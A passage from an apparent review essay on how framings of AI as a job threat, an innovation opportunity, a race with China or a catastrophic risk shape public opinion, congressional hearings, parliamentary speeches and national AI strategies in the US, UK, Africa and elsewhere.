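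The researchers also gave people the chance to sign a real petition on Change.org. The pessimistic statement had no significant effect on willingness to sign, while the optimistic statement reduced it by 3 points and the balanced statement by 3.5. This is some evidence against the claim that warnings about jobs mobilize people, though the statements also included a politician's promise, which may have made some readers less willing to sign.

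In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, about 43 per cent of participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3 per cent, some 340 people, did so, even though they only had to click a link and sign. The researchers could not match the signatures to the statements people had read, so they can't say whether any framing affected actual signing. Most experiments on AI framing measure only stated intentions, and this gap suggests discounting those intentions heavily.

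The effects also faded within about two months. When the team questioned 2,991 of the same people again, it found no remaining differences in their views on intervention or on any policy. Donald Trump's election and the collapse of the German government had happened in between, and may have outweighed the effect of a few paragraphs. A bill can spend many months in a legislature, and voters would have to encounter a framing repeatedly for its effect to last that long.

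### The race with China

*AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports an experiment from 2018, before most Americans had used a chatbot. It tested Americans' responses to arguments for and against racing China on AI. All participants first read that analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. Some then read a short article saying that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead. Others read one of two articles warning that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war. One quoted Elon Musk, and the other quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

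Participants said whether they agreed that the country should invest more in military AI, even if this made the race worse, and that it should cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages. On average they weakly agreed with both. Only the article quoting Musk made a difference, lowering agreement with military investment by 27 per cent. The Hawking article contained the same warning about war but had little effect, so the result may depend on the speaker or the exact wording rather than on catastrophic framing. The article about staying ahead may have had little effect because everyone, including the comparison group, had already read about an arms race.

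By 2026, opponents of AI regulation commonly argued that strict rules would let China take the lead, and pollsters were asking about this argument directly. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz 2026) describes an April survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling firm Change Research. Most preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead as a result. Support was lower among Republicans than Democrats, but more Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it. The firm had found much the same in March 2025, when a majority also wanted to keep the American lead and slow China's progress.

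Surveys that don't mention a cost give a different impression. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72 per cent of Americans rated the importance of leading the world in AI at 6 or more out of 10. RAND treated this as a "resounding yes" to whether the public shares the government's view that AI is a contest the country must win. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43 per cent called American leadership extremely or very important and another 34 per cent called it somewhat important, so a politician could truthfully cite either 43 per cent or the combined 77 per cent.

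None of this contradicts Change Research's finding, because people can want the lead and still be willing to risk it. But the question about trade-offs is also biased. Respondents were told that rules could "potentially" lead to the loss of that lead, but not what losing it would mean, whereas an opponent of a bill would talk about Chinese weapons and lost jobs. At least one poll also had a sponsor with an interest in the result. The Human Artistry Campaign, whose members include actors, musicians and writers with jobs at risk from AI, sponsored the poll reported in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026).

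### How the alternative changes the answer

A poll can find a majority for or against the same proposal, depending on the alternative it offers. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely American voters, 63 per cent chose a ban on AI systems more powerful than today's when the alternative was no regulation, but only 21 per cent did when the alternative was mandatory safety standards. Support for an identically worded ban on local data centres was 57 per cent when the alternative was a data centre without rules on AI, and 38 per cent when it was a data centre subject to such rules.

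Many of the people who chose a ban were therefore rejecting the absence of rules. Citing the 63 per cent as public demand for prohibition, or the 21 per cent as evidence of trust in AI companies, would misread the results. The wording of the no-regulation option may also have made it less popular, because it placed all responsibility for illegal activity on users, while the standards option promised protection against bioweapons and AI that evades human control.

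Across eight questions about federal oversight, support ranged from 59 to 78 per cent. It was lowest for national security testing of the most capable models, while 71 per cent supported mandatory safety testing before release. The security framing may have reduced support, but the proposals themselves also differed, and respondents were not randomly assigned to one label or the other. Security testing had the support of 65 per cent of Republicans and 56 per cent of Democrats, while support for safety testing was about the same in both parties. Security framing might therefore help a sponsor who needs Republican votes, even if it lowers support overall.

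The same survey found that 84 per cent wanted Congress to make sure that someone addresses the risk of losing control of AI. Existential risk still came last in the message test, probably because the two surveys gave people different tasks. People can agree that a danger deserves attention without ranking it above others, but in the message test an extinction warning had to compete with warnings about jobs or children. Legislators choosing what to work on face a task more like the message test. Trippenbach's paper cites a 2025 survey of five countries in which AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem.

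### Workplaces, policing and war

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment, in which people chose between packages of rules. The researchers surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Each package put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either governments or technology firms, and operated at either national or international level. The researchers varied these features at random to measure how much each one changed the chance that people would choose a package.

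People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a package that put safety first than one that put innovation first (roughly 56 per cent compared with 44 per cent). The gaps on the other two features were about a quarter as large. The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, weaker in India, and not statistically significant in China.

Participants considered packages for AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare, after reading a balanced account of the benefits and risks of each. Their preference for safety was about the same in all three. They didn't care more about innovation when the subject was war, as they should have if talk of military AI automatically made people think about winning a race. But the introductions didn't mention falling behind a rival, so the experiment isn't a direct test of race framing.

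Views on who should make the rules did change with how AI was used. Respondents had no clear preference between governments and firms for rules on AI at work, but preferred governments for policing and warfare. They mildly favoured international over national rules for work and policing, and favoured them more strongly for warfare. A framing might therefore affect the design of a law more than the demand for one. Presenting AI as a threat to jobs could leave the public open to self-regulation by companies, while presenting it as a weapon could build support for a treaty. However, Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference, and these are the countries whose participation would matter most to a treaty.

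Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people with high incomes, high levels of education and managerial or professional jobs put less weight than everyone else on safety relative to innovation, and more on government authority relative to self-regulation. Legislators and senior officials tend to come from this group, so they might write weaker safety rules than the public would like but still put a government agency in charge of enforcing them.

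## What hearings and parliamentary speeches show

Speeches, hearings and public messages show which framings politicians choose, rather than the ones researchers choose for experiments, and what politicians propose to do about the problems they describe.

### How researchers turn speech into data

To compare thousands of speeches, researchers code them, or sort them into categories under written rules. The easiest method is to search for keywords, as Schiff did with the Twitter messages about AI that he studied. He counted a message as ethics framing if it contained a word from his ethics list, and he counted a message with words from two lists under both. Anyone can repeat such a count, but, as with mentions of national security, it can group people who want regulation with people who oppose it.

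Keyword searches also return irrelevant sentences. In *CoCoHD*, Hiray, Liu and colleagues (2024) collected data on 32,697 hearings of the US Congress from 1997 to January 2024 and tested the dataset on fossil fuels. They searched one committee's hearings for sentences with energy-related words, read 1,000 of those sentences and judged 291 irrelevant. They then trained language models on the labelled sentences. The model that classified sentences by relevance did better than the one that classified them by whether they favoured fossil fuels, and research on framing needs the second kind of classification.

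A researcher who reads every word can avoid both problems but can cover only a handful of hearings, and another reader may disagree with the result. A newer option is to give a large language model the instructions a human coder would get, then check a sample of its answers against a person's.

### AI and work in 33 parliaments

Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, applied this approach to what politicians say about AI and work. They collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They used word lists in many languages to find 19,411 speeches that might concern AI, then had Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, read those and keep the 5,317 that connected AI with work.

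For each of these speeches, the model recorded a diagnosis (AI is a threat to workers, an opportunity, or both) and up to two responses from a list of four. The researchers didn't tell the model which party a speaker belonged to or what they expected to find. The table gives each response as a share of all responses politicians mentioned.

| Response | Examples | Share of mentions |
|---|---|---|
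| Enablement and investment | Infrastructure, help for firms that adopt AI | 55.2% |
| Regulation and restriction | Safeguards, limits on surveillance, moratoria, robot taxes | 21.8% |
| Training | Reskilling, lessons in using AI | 20.6% |
| Compensation | Unemployment insurance, basic income, shorter working hours | 2.3% |

People checked 728 of the model's decisions. The lead human coder read 538 speeches, and the model's decisions about whether a speech concerned AI and work matched the coder's 97.8 per cent of the time. For diagnoses and responses, the researchers used an F1 score, which falls when the model adds labels the coder didn't choose or misses ones the coder did. The model scored 0.89 on diagnoses and 0.88 on responses, where 1 is perfect. A second person coded 190 speeches picked for their difficulty. Agreement on relevance dropped to 85.8 per cent and the score for responses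 to 0.83, while the score for diagnoses stayed at 0.89. These are good results for such a vague task, though the researchers gave the model only speeches that matched the word lists.

Politicians who described AI as a threat mostly proposed regulation or restriction, and those who described it as an opportunity overwhelmingly proposed investment and support for adoption. If how politicians describe AI influences what they propose, framing it as a near-term harm should tend to produce rules, and framing it as innovation should tend to produce spending. That would fit Brodeur and colleagues' experiment, in which praise for AI mainly raised support for subsidies. Battiston and colleagues found that pessimism about jobs left the public without clear policy preferences, but politicians who warn about jobs generally seem to favor a particular policy.

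A politician's ideology could produce both the diagnosis of AI as a threat or an opportunity and the policy response. Someone on the radical left who already wants strict rules for employers has a reason to describe AI as a threat to workers. About nine in ten radical-left speeches with a clear diagnosis mentioned a threat, and fewer than one in three mentioned an opportunity. Conservative, liberal, Christian democratic and radical-right speakers mentioned an opportunity in 80 to 86 per cent of such speeches and a threat in about a third. Greens mentioned threats more often than opportunities but called for regulation and investment equally often.

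Workers at risk from automation are more likely than others to vote for the radical right. Its politicians could have presented AI as a threat to those voters' jobs, but they talked about it much as mainstream conservatives did. Chueri and Törnberg think parties fit AI into the political language they already use, and talk of national strength suits the radical right better than talk of workplace regulation. On that reading, a party's traditions affect how it frames AI more than its voters' exposure to harm does.

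Party affiliation can't fully explain the link between diagnosis and response, because the link also appears among social democrats, who mentioned threats and opportunities about equally often. Still, a trade unionist and a business minister in the same social democratic party can want different things. The response may also shape the diagnosis, since a minister with an investment plan to announce will naturally describe an opportunity. Because the same model classified both from the same text, a call for rules may also have made it more likely to label the diagnosis a threat.

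Politicians from governing parties were more likely than those in opposition to describe AI as an opportunity and propose investment, while opposition politicians leaned toward describing it as a threat and proposing regulation. This held after the researchers controlled for party family, country and year. They didn't track individual parties as they entered office, so they can't say that governing changes how a party talks. But the politicians with the most control over budgets and government bills are also the most likely to use innovation framing.

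In a more exploratory analysis, Chueri and Törnberg grouped the speeches by topic. Protection for copyright, creative work and the media made up 36 per cent of the content in the regulation category, rules meant to be compatible with innovation made up 24 per cent, and algorithmic management, platform work and human oversight made up only 13 per cent. In the threat category, 53 per cent of the content was about job losses and insecure incomes, but 15 per cent was about falling behind in the AI economy, which is close to the race strand of security framing. A politician worried about falling behind might well want investment rather than rules.

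The share of all speeches that were about AI rose from 1.06 per cent in 2023 to 1.70 per cent in early 2026. Among AI speeches, the share that dealt with work rose from 18 to 34 per cent, so by 2026 roughly one speech in 170 was about AI and work. Parties differed much more in what they said about the subject than in how often they raised it.

The coding covers only work, so it compares near-term harm framing with innovation framing and leaves out most other framings. The sample would have excluded a speech about extinction or AI-designed weapons unless it also mentioned jobs. Chueri and Törnberg also point out that speeches don't measure enacted policy. A parliament could talk mostly about investment and spend very little, or pass a strict workplace law after a short debate.

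### Whether Congress follows the public

Politicians may take up a framing because the public is already using it. Using weekly counts of tweets from 2017 to 2019, Schiff found that Congress followed the public on AI in general and on its economic side, but not on ethics. By his keyword count, 417 of the congressional tweets concerned innovation, 413 ethics and 187 competition with other countries.

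When the public's tweets about AI rose by one standard deviation, a large but not unusual weekly change, members of Congress posted about 1.5 more tweets about AI than their usual 6.7, an increase of 22 per cent. The increase was 20 per cent for tweets about innovation, 13 per cent for ethics and 4 per cent for competition, though the last two were not statistically significant. Increases in Congress's tweets were associated with changes of only 1 to 3 per cent in the public's. These comparisons cover the same week and so don't show who moved first, but Schiff also tested whether tweets in the previous two weeks predicted later ones and found the same pattern.

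The result for ethics is weaker than it sounds. Congress posted only about two tweets a week on the subject, too few to detect a modest effect, and by a rough calculation chance alone could explain the gap between 13 and 20 per cent. The public in this study was also limited to people who used the hashtag #AI, who were a poor sample of voters because many of them probably worked in technology or followed it closely.

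Schiff found that the share of Congress's AI tweets about ethics rose from almost none to about half in three years, overtaking innovation, while the share about competition rose from almost none to about a quarter. Among the public, the share about ethics rose only from 5 or 6 per cent to 8 per cent. Near-term harm framing apparently spread through Congress without much pressure from people tweeting about AI. Journalists, researchers and campaign groups are plausible sources, but his tests didn't find a clear effect of *New York Times* coverage on how much Congress tweeted about ethics either.

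### Six Senate hearings after ChatGPT

Legislators get ideas more directly from hearings, where they invite and question witnesses. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The hearings covered journalism, election deepfakes, the views of industry insiders and general rules for AI. She grouped statements of a few lines each from 15 hours of testimony into themes to find out which beliefs industry witnesses and senators shared.

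She found three shared beliefs: that AI would bring enormous benefits, that its development was inevitable, and that American companies were building it in line with American values. She calls the last belief AI nationalism, and it overlaps with the framing of AI as a race. Senator Chris Coons, for example, contrasted AI that reinforced the values of the Chinese Communist Party with AI that would strengthen open markets and democracy.

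Leach argues that senators repeated the industry's hopes without its caveats. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told them that AI might one day help with climate change and cancer but that current systems couldn't. At the next hearing the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". Blumenthal may have got the idea from Altman, but many people were making the same prediction in 2023.

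The belief that AI development is inevitable had the clearest effect on what senators would consider. Two witnesses, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause. Blumenthal dismissed the idea, saying, "I don't think it's going to happen." Leach concludes that Blumenthal ruled out slowing AI down because he thought nobody could stop it.

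The rest of Blumenthal's remark complicates her reading. He compared AI to a gold rush with no rules and too few law enforcers to prevent crimes, which is an argument for regulation. He believed development would continue, which ruled out a pause but, if anything, strengthened his case for other rules. He may also have been predicting that Congress and the companies would never agree to a pause, rather than making a general claim about technology.

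Leach describes the witnesses as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, counting ten of sixteen, but her own list has 21 names. She labels eight of them as industry and gives five more some present or past tie to it. The other eight came from universities, the media and a state government. A tie to industry also doesn't show whose side a witness took. She places Bengio partly in industry, although he had asked companies to stop training their most powerful models.

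Her premises also affect what she finds. She was looking for beliefs that rested on the industry's view of the public interest, so she was likely to find some. She also holds that AI models copy without learning or knowing anything, and treats forecasts of large benefits mostly as hype. AI's progress since the hearings has made that view hard to defend, and some of the testimony she criticizes now looks like reasonable forecasting. Her point that senators heard more about future benefits than about who would receive them doesn't depend on her view of AI.

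A larger problem is that she had no comparison group. To show that industry witnesses shaped what senators believed, she would need similar hearings without them. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023) is the transcript of one such hearing, held in September 2023 with three witnesses from think tanks. Mitt Romney, the senior Republican there, said that for him "the frightening side has the edge". Maggie Hassan, who chaired it, wanted all AI hardware eventually to be restricted to running only safe systems.

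That seems to support Leach, since senators sounded more worried when no companies were present. But both senators made these remarks before any witness had spoken, at a hearing whose stated subject was threats to national security. Their choice of subject could explain both the witnesses they invited and their gloomy tone.

The beliefs that Leach associates with light regulation were also used at this hearing to support stricter rules. At the hearings Leach studied, William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia had said that the AI genie was already out of the bottle, and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Jeff Alstott of the think tank RAND told Hassan and Romney that if dangerous systems spread, putting the genie back would be very difficult, so the government should oversee the hardware, training and release of powerful AI. He also appealed to national advantage, saying that oversight would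 make the United States more competitive. He proposed that owners of computing clusters with more than 10,000 advanced chips report them to the government. One hearing is too few for a proper comparison, but it shows that the same belief can support very different responses.

### A red line at the House China committee

On 25 June 2025, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on why American AI must lead. A short exchange in the full transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), shows how hard speech can be to code.

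Near the end, Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked Mark Beall what red line the United States could not let China cross. Beall, a former Pentagon official, handles government affairs for the AI Policy Network. He replied that the danger began with a system able to build its own successors and "take control of its own destiny". At that point, he said, the government had to get involved in testing and evaluation. Moran said he absolutely agreed, compared the moment to when the United States became a superpower, and ended with "We have to win this race".

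Moran's question uses the race framing and proposes nothing. Beall's answer uses catastrophic framing, since he warns of loss of control whichever country builds the system, and he calls for government testing. Moran agrees, then returns to the race, again without proposing anything. A researcher who coded the whole exchange as one unit could record a warning about loss of control, a call for testing and a congressman's agreement. Coding each turn separately would show that only the witness made a proposal, which is a better guide to legislation because Beall doesn't have a vote. A keyword search would probably have counted Moran's turns as competition and missed his agreement.

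Beall had made more specific requests in his opening remarks, asking Congress for a classified programme to measure the risks of loss of control and of AI as a weapon, and for narrow talks with China if uncontrollable systems seemed close. In his written statement, Beall (2025) also wrote that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived" and that a treaty might be necessary, but he didn't mention a treaty when he spoke. He may have been short of time, or thought that a committee set up to compete with China would dislike the idea.

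Other members asked about stricter measures. Ro Khanna, a Democrat, asked whether some high-risk uses of AI should require outside checks. Jack Clark of the AI developer Anthropic said it was too early for that and that experts first had to agree on the tests, ideally within a year. He had already told the committee that he expected extremely powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027. On that schedule, even the design of the tests would barely be finished before such AI arrived.

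Clark did want Congress to invest in federal testing of AI through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which works with developers. Jill Tokuda, a Democrat, pointed out that CAISI's parent agency faced losing up to 20 per cent of its staff. When she asked whether Congress should increase funding instead, Clark praised the agency's work but didn't ask for a particular sum. Nobody at the hearing named a budget for the testing, although it was proposed as a response to catastrophic risk.

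The committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, used several framings in one opening statement. He described a chatbot that encouraged a teenager to get rid of his parents, showed a Chinese robot dog firing a machine gun, and played a clip from *The Matrix* in which humans fight a rogue AI army. He was still working on a bill requiring human-level AI to be aligned with human values, but on the same day he and the Republican chair, John Moolenaar, introduced a bill to ban federal agencies from using Chinese and Russian AI models. Under Kingdon's multiple streams account, the ban would have the better chance because its sponsors had a text ready while the committee's attention was on China.

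Dusty Johnson, a Republican, showed how framing AI as a race can make safety look like a disadvantage when he asked whether putting safety first would make it harder to win. Clark said there had been no trade-off so far, and compared safety research to the seat belts and airbags that help sell cars. Thomas Mahnken, a defence analyst, answered "Absolutely" and worried that the country would hamper itself by dwelling on everything that could go wrong. Neither man proposed a law, but Mahnken's answer gives legislators a reason to vote against safety rules.

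### Fears of destruction at a House roundtable

On 16 April 2026, two House Oversight subcommittees held an informal roundtable on AI and American power. The Office of Rep. Eric Burlison (2026) announced that the chairs wanted to know how Congress could relieve "the strains on AI that hinder economic growth". In the House Oversight Committee's *Burlison Opens Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence and American Prosperity* (2026), Burlison, a Missouri Republican, described every gap in American leadership as a weakness that rivals would exploit, praised President Trump for revoking his predecessor's AI rules, and welcomed new data centres and power plants.

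Other members were much more anxious. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news report from the Office of Rep. Dave Min that Newsday also carried, quotes several of them. The table shows the codes for their remarks and for Burlison's prepared speech.

| Speaker | Diagnosis | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Eric Burlison, Republican | The United States could lose its lead to China | Fewer rules, more data centres and power |
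| Eli Crane, Republican | The AI race may mean "engineering our own destruction" | None reported |
| Maxwell Frost, Democrat | AI could outpace lawmakers, with disastrous results | "Common sense guardrails", which he doubted Congress would pass |
| Dave Min, Democrat | AI's effects on ordinary people could lead to a "revolution" | None beyond a call to think ahead |
| William Timmons, Republican | AI can put real people in pornographic images | Possibly making it illegal |
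| Robert Atkinson, invited speaker | Nobody knows enough about how AI models work | Federal money for safety research |

Crane's fear was the most extreme, and the report mentions no remedy from him. Burlison's race framing and Timmons's question about sexual images each came with something a legislator could put into a bill. Frost wanted rules but didn't say which, at least in the remarks the reporter quoted.

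Atkinson made the most specific proposal on safety, though he rejected Crane's diagnosis. He runs the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that favours faster adoption of technology. He told the members that he didn't think AI was "going to kill us", but that the government should seriously fund safety research. His main argument was economic. According to ITIF's *Comments to House Oversight Regarding AI and American Power* (2026), productivity growth one percentage point a year faster than forecast would make the American economy 22 per cent larger by 2045 and cut annual deficits by $640 billion. People who disagree about whether AI could destroy humanity can therefore agree to fund the same research, and a sponsor who needs votes for it may not have to settle that disagreement.

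The roundtable sounded more fearful than the China committee's hearing, but the two are hard to compare. The hearing's source is a complete transcript, while the roundtable's is a short article with "angst" in its headline that doesn't list the speakers' policy recommendations. The committees also had different members and purposes. After the hearing and shortly before the roundtable, Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model because it appeared able to break into the systems of banks and government agencies. Many members brought this up, and they may have been reacting to the model itself rather than to anyone's framing of it.

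## What national AI strategies say about risk and what they propose

Several politicians at the House hearing and roundtable named a danger without proposing a response. That is harder to do in a national AI strategy, because readers can check whether officials propose a measure against each risk they mention, put an agency in charge and set a date.

A national AI strategy is only a public statement. Governments can usually publish one without a vote, and many strategies have no budget or legal force. Officials also have a reason to sound ambitious, because they know that investors and rival governments will read the strategies. When a strategy names a risk but proposes no measure to address it, the omission is therefore better evidence of the government's priorities than a proposal would be, since even a promise would have been easy to make. The exception is a risk that the government already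 handles in a law or a separate defence strategy.

### American documents from 2016 to 2020

For his 2023 study of US federal policy, Schiff read 63 documents (about 2,300 pages) that the government had listed as key to its AI strategy, most of them from the executive branch. He coded each paragraph for frames, problems and solutions, and recorded the events and statistics that officials gave as reasons to act.

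He sorted most of these into two groups. The "traditional" group contains economic, technical and military concerns, so it mixes innovation and security framing. The "transformative" group contains social and ethical concerns and is close to near-term harm framing.

| What Schiff counted | Economic, technical or military | Social or ethical |
|---|---|---|
| Documents that use the frame at all | Innovation 59, geopolitics 37 | 57 |
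| Documents in which the frame dominates | Innovation 40, geopolitics 4 | 12 |
| Documents that mention at least one such event | 40 | 10 |
| Documents that cite at least one such statistic | 31 | 13 |
| Share of all events mentioned | 96% | 4% |
| Share of all statistics cited | 84% | 16% |

Ethics appeared in nearly every document, but mostly in introductions and mission statements. Officials seldom cited wrongful arrests, sexist hiring software or self-driving car crashes, although the press had covered all of them. They also hardly mentioned Stephen Hawking's and Elon Musk's warnings, and almost never framed AI risk as catastrophic. Federal officials used the vocabulary of ethics but cited little of the evidence that, in Kingdon's terms, turns a condition into a problem.

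The proposals were also mostly traditional. Four kinds made up 53 per cent of the solutions Schiff coded: cooperation (chiefly between government and industry), research and adoption, access to data, and workforce training. Officials mentioned the public in 46 documents but called for public engagement in only 24.

When officials did propose a measure to address an ethical problem, they often justified it as a way to increase AI use. The Department of Commerce, for example, worried that suspicions of bias might slow public acceptance of AI. A measure meant to win trust is easier to drop once people are using the product anyway, though the motive may not matter much to a job applicant, who benefits from a test for bias either way. Schiff concedes that turning ethical goals into routine engineering practice could still be progress.

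He suggests three reasons why so little of the ethical language became policy. First, officials favoured problems that seemed to have a technical fix, such as privacy, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) admitted in 2019 that it was unclear how to put ethical considerations into AI standards. Second, they favoured solutions that fit prevailing values. Calls to retrain workers were widespread, but hardly any document proposed a stronger safety net or redistributive taxes. Third, agencies tend to stick to the kinds of problems they already handle. A road safety regulator knows how to respond to a car crash, but no agency is responsible for inequality, so a broad concern gets less attention as it passes from a government-wide document to the agencies that would have to act.

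If Schiff is right, a campaigner who persuades officials to adopt a new framing still needs a measure that seems workable and an agency with the power to carry it out. Schiff offers these as possible explanations and did not test them against others, such as lobbying. He also coded everything alone, and he reported totals for problems and for solutions rather than how often each risk had its own measure.

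### Goals and instruments in other countries

Azin and Zandhessami (2025), in *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies*, tried to measure how closely national AI strategies connect their objectives to policy instruments. Two coders looked for 12 kinds of objective and 10 kinds of instrument in each strategy, then scored every pairing of an objective with an instrument. A pair scored 1 if both appeared in the document, 2 if the text implied a connection and 3 if it explained one.

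Economic competitiveness was an objective in 95 per cent of the strategies, and ethical or responsible AI in 85 per cent. Explicit links between competitiveness and research funding appeared in 85 per cent, and explicit links between ethics and regulation in 68 per cent. Part of the gap between those last two figures exists because fewer strategies had an ethics objective. If all four figures are shares of the whole sample, about 89 per cent of the strategies that aimed at competitiveness tied it to research funding, and 80 per cent of those that aimed at ethics tied it to regulation.

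These numbers may be unreliable. The paper gives its sample as "15-20" strategies and lists 20, but 68 per cent of 20 is 13.6, which isn't a whole number, so at least one percentage must have been calculated from a different number of strategies. Azin and Zandhessami also count ethics and regulation among the best-matched pairs while calling ethics the most common mismatch. All the strategies they list date from 2021 or earlier. The study is weak evidence for the popular complaint that governments write about ethics and do nothing. If anything, the figures suggest that most strategies with an ethics goal at least mentioned a related rule.

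A larger study, *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026), found a sharper divide between broad and specific commitments. Faveri and Bhasin searched 205 countries and territories for AI strategies and found that 95 had published one. They coded 74 national strategies that were public and in English, along with three regional ones, and recorded which goals, approaches and principles each contained.

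| Element | Strategies out of 74 |
|---|---|
| Support for national AI research | 71 |
| Ethical use of AI as a principle | 68 |
| Building national capacity | 61 |
| Becoming a leader in AI | 59 |
| Human dignity; diversity and inclusion | Fewer than 35 each |
| Public consultation; a focus on laws and regulation | Fewer than 30 each |
| Human rights as a goal | 23 |
| National security as a goal | 15 |

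Almost every government endorsed ethical AI, but fewer than a third made human rights a goal and most didn't propose to consult the public. Faveri and Bhasin warn of "ethics washing", in which governments adopt ethical language without acting on it. The low figure for legislation is consistent with that concern. However, each theme was coded only as present or absent, so a single sentence counted as much as a whole chapter. The table therefore shows how widespread a theme is, not how seriously governments took it.

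National security was even rarer, which is surprising given how much American politicians talk about it. Faveri and Bhasin suggest that some governments may cover AI and security in separate strategies, as Canada does in its defence industrial strategy. By contrast, 59 governments wanted to be leaders in AI. This suggests that most countries think of leadership as an economic matter, and that framing AI as a security race is more typical of the United States and China than of the rest of the world.

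Faveri and Bhasin conclude that strategies are becoming more alike, especially since 2020. Their evidence for the speed of that change is weak because they plotted raw counts, even though 18 of the strategies date from 2019 and only 5 from 2022.

### Development and safety in thirteen African countries

A government with urgent shortages in other areas might present AI mainly as a chance to catch up. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) examined whether this holds in strategies and policy frameworks from thirteen African countries and the African Union. They read each document in full and rated how much it emphasized development and how much it emphasized safety.

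Development rated "High" in all fourteen strategies. Safety rated "High" only in Nigeria and Morocco, and "Low" in six countries: Côte d'Ivoire, Senegal, Egypt, Zambia, Benin and Mauritania. Nigeria's strategy includes a formal framework for assessing risks, and Kenya's treats job losses and the power of technology platforms as problems for government to address.

Nearly all the risks that did appear were near-term, such as disinformation, biased algorithms, privacy violations and cybercrime. Officials gave little space to the concentration of power in a few companies or states, or to highly capable systems escaping human oversight. Iluobe and Selvan's explanation, which resembles Schiff's point about agencies, is that disinformation and privacy violations have identifiable victims and fit existing rules, while a government that worries about dependence on foreign AI may not know what to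 do about it.

They argue that safety can't wait, because disinformation and the misuse of surveillance are already harming people on the continent. They also warn that many governments lack the staff and institutions to carry out the safety measures they have written down. Ethiopia's strategy rated "Med-High" for safety, but its leaders' speeches and press releases rated "Low". A researcher who coded only the strategy would think the government is more worried about safety than its leaders sound.

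The ratings are judgments by two people who want African governments to do more about safety, and another reader might rate a country one step higher or lower. The uniform emphasis on development is harder to dispute, though it may partly come from copying. Faveri and Bhasin found that African national strategies closely follow the African Union's, and suggest that governments with little capacity of their own used it as a template.

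### The American plan of 2025

The White House's *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) combines race framing with innovation framing. Its introduction compares AI to the space race and promises the winner "a new golden age of human flourishing". Most of its proposals aim to reduce regulation, speed up permits for data centres, increase the electricity supply and widen adoption of AI. The introduction discusses risk in a short paragraph near the end, which covers preventing theft and misuse and watching for "emerging and unforeseen risks".

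The body of the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, is more specific than that paragraph suggests. It pairs several risks with a measure and a lead agency.

| Risk | Recommended measure | Lead agency |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes used as false evidence in court | Consider a formal guideline and a voluntary test for detecting them | NIST |
| Frontier models that behave unpredictably | A research programme on how models work and how to control them | Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency |
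| Attacks on critical infrastructure | A centre for sharing information about AI threats | Department of Homeland Security |
| Workers displaced by AI | Rapid retraining, paid for from existing discretionary funds "where appropriate" | Department of Labor |

None of the four measures has a deadline, and those for deepfakes and displaced workers are especially easy to put off. The plan is firmer on biology. According to the Hopkins *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, it would require every institution with federal research funding to buy synthetic genetic material only from suppliers that screen orders and customers, and would create a way to enforce this. Both the security framing and the catastrophic framing cover biological attack, and the government already had a way to act on it, because it could attach the condition to its grants.

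The White House wanted research on frontier models because the military can't rely on systems it doesn't understand, but someone afraid of losing control of AI would ask for much the same research. IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan* quotes a similar argument for testing American frontier models for national security risks, namely that the dangers in these models are "likely to be a preview" of what foreign adversaries will soon have. Supporters of catastrophic framing could therefore get some of the research and testing they want from a government that never uses that framing.

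The White House plan gave less weight to near-term harms. The White House told NIST to delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on managing AI risks. It also ordered a review of Federal Trade Commission investigations begun under President Biden, to see whether they unduly burdened AI innovation. Sexual deepfakes were an exception, but the plan cited a law that President Trump had already signed to address them.

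The plan isn't formally binding and doesn't require any agency to act, as the law firm Latham & Watkins explains, so AGORA's label "enacted" could mislead a reader. Trump signed three executive orders alongside the plan, on federal purchases of "biased" AI models, permits for data centres and exports of American AI. All three advanced themes that the plan put first, which immediately gave the race and innovation agenda some legal force. None dealt with the risks in the table, so the measures against those risks remained recommendations.

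### The British, European and Chinese plans

Britain's plan is a clearer case of innovation framing. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), led by the technology entrepreneur Matt Clifford, has 50 recommendations for growing the AI industry, spreading the use of AI and improving products and services. It addresses the danger posed by frontier models mainly through the AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute. Computer Weekly's *The AI Opportunities Action Plan is recommended reading* reproduces the recommendation to "support and grow" the institute and its research on testing models. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the plan also calls for the institute to be properly funded, especially to test frontier models before release.

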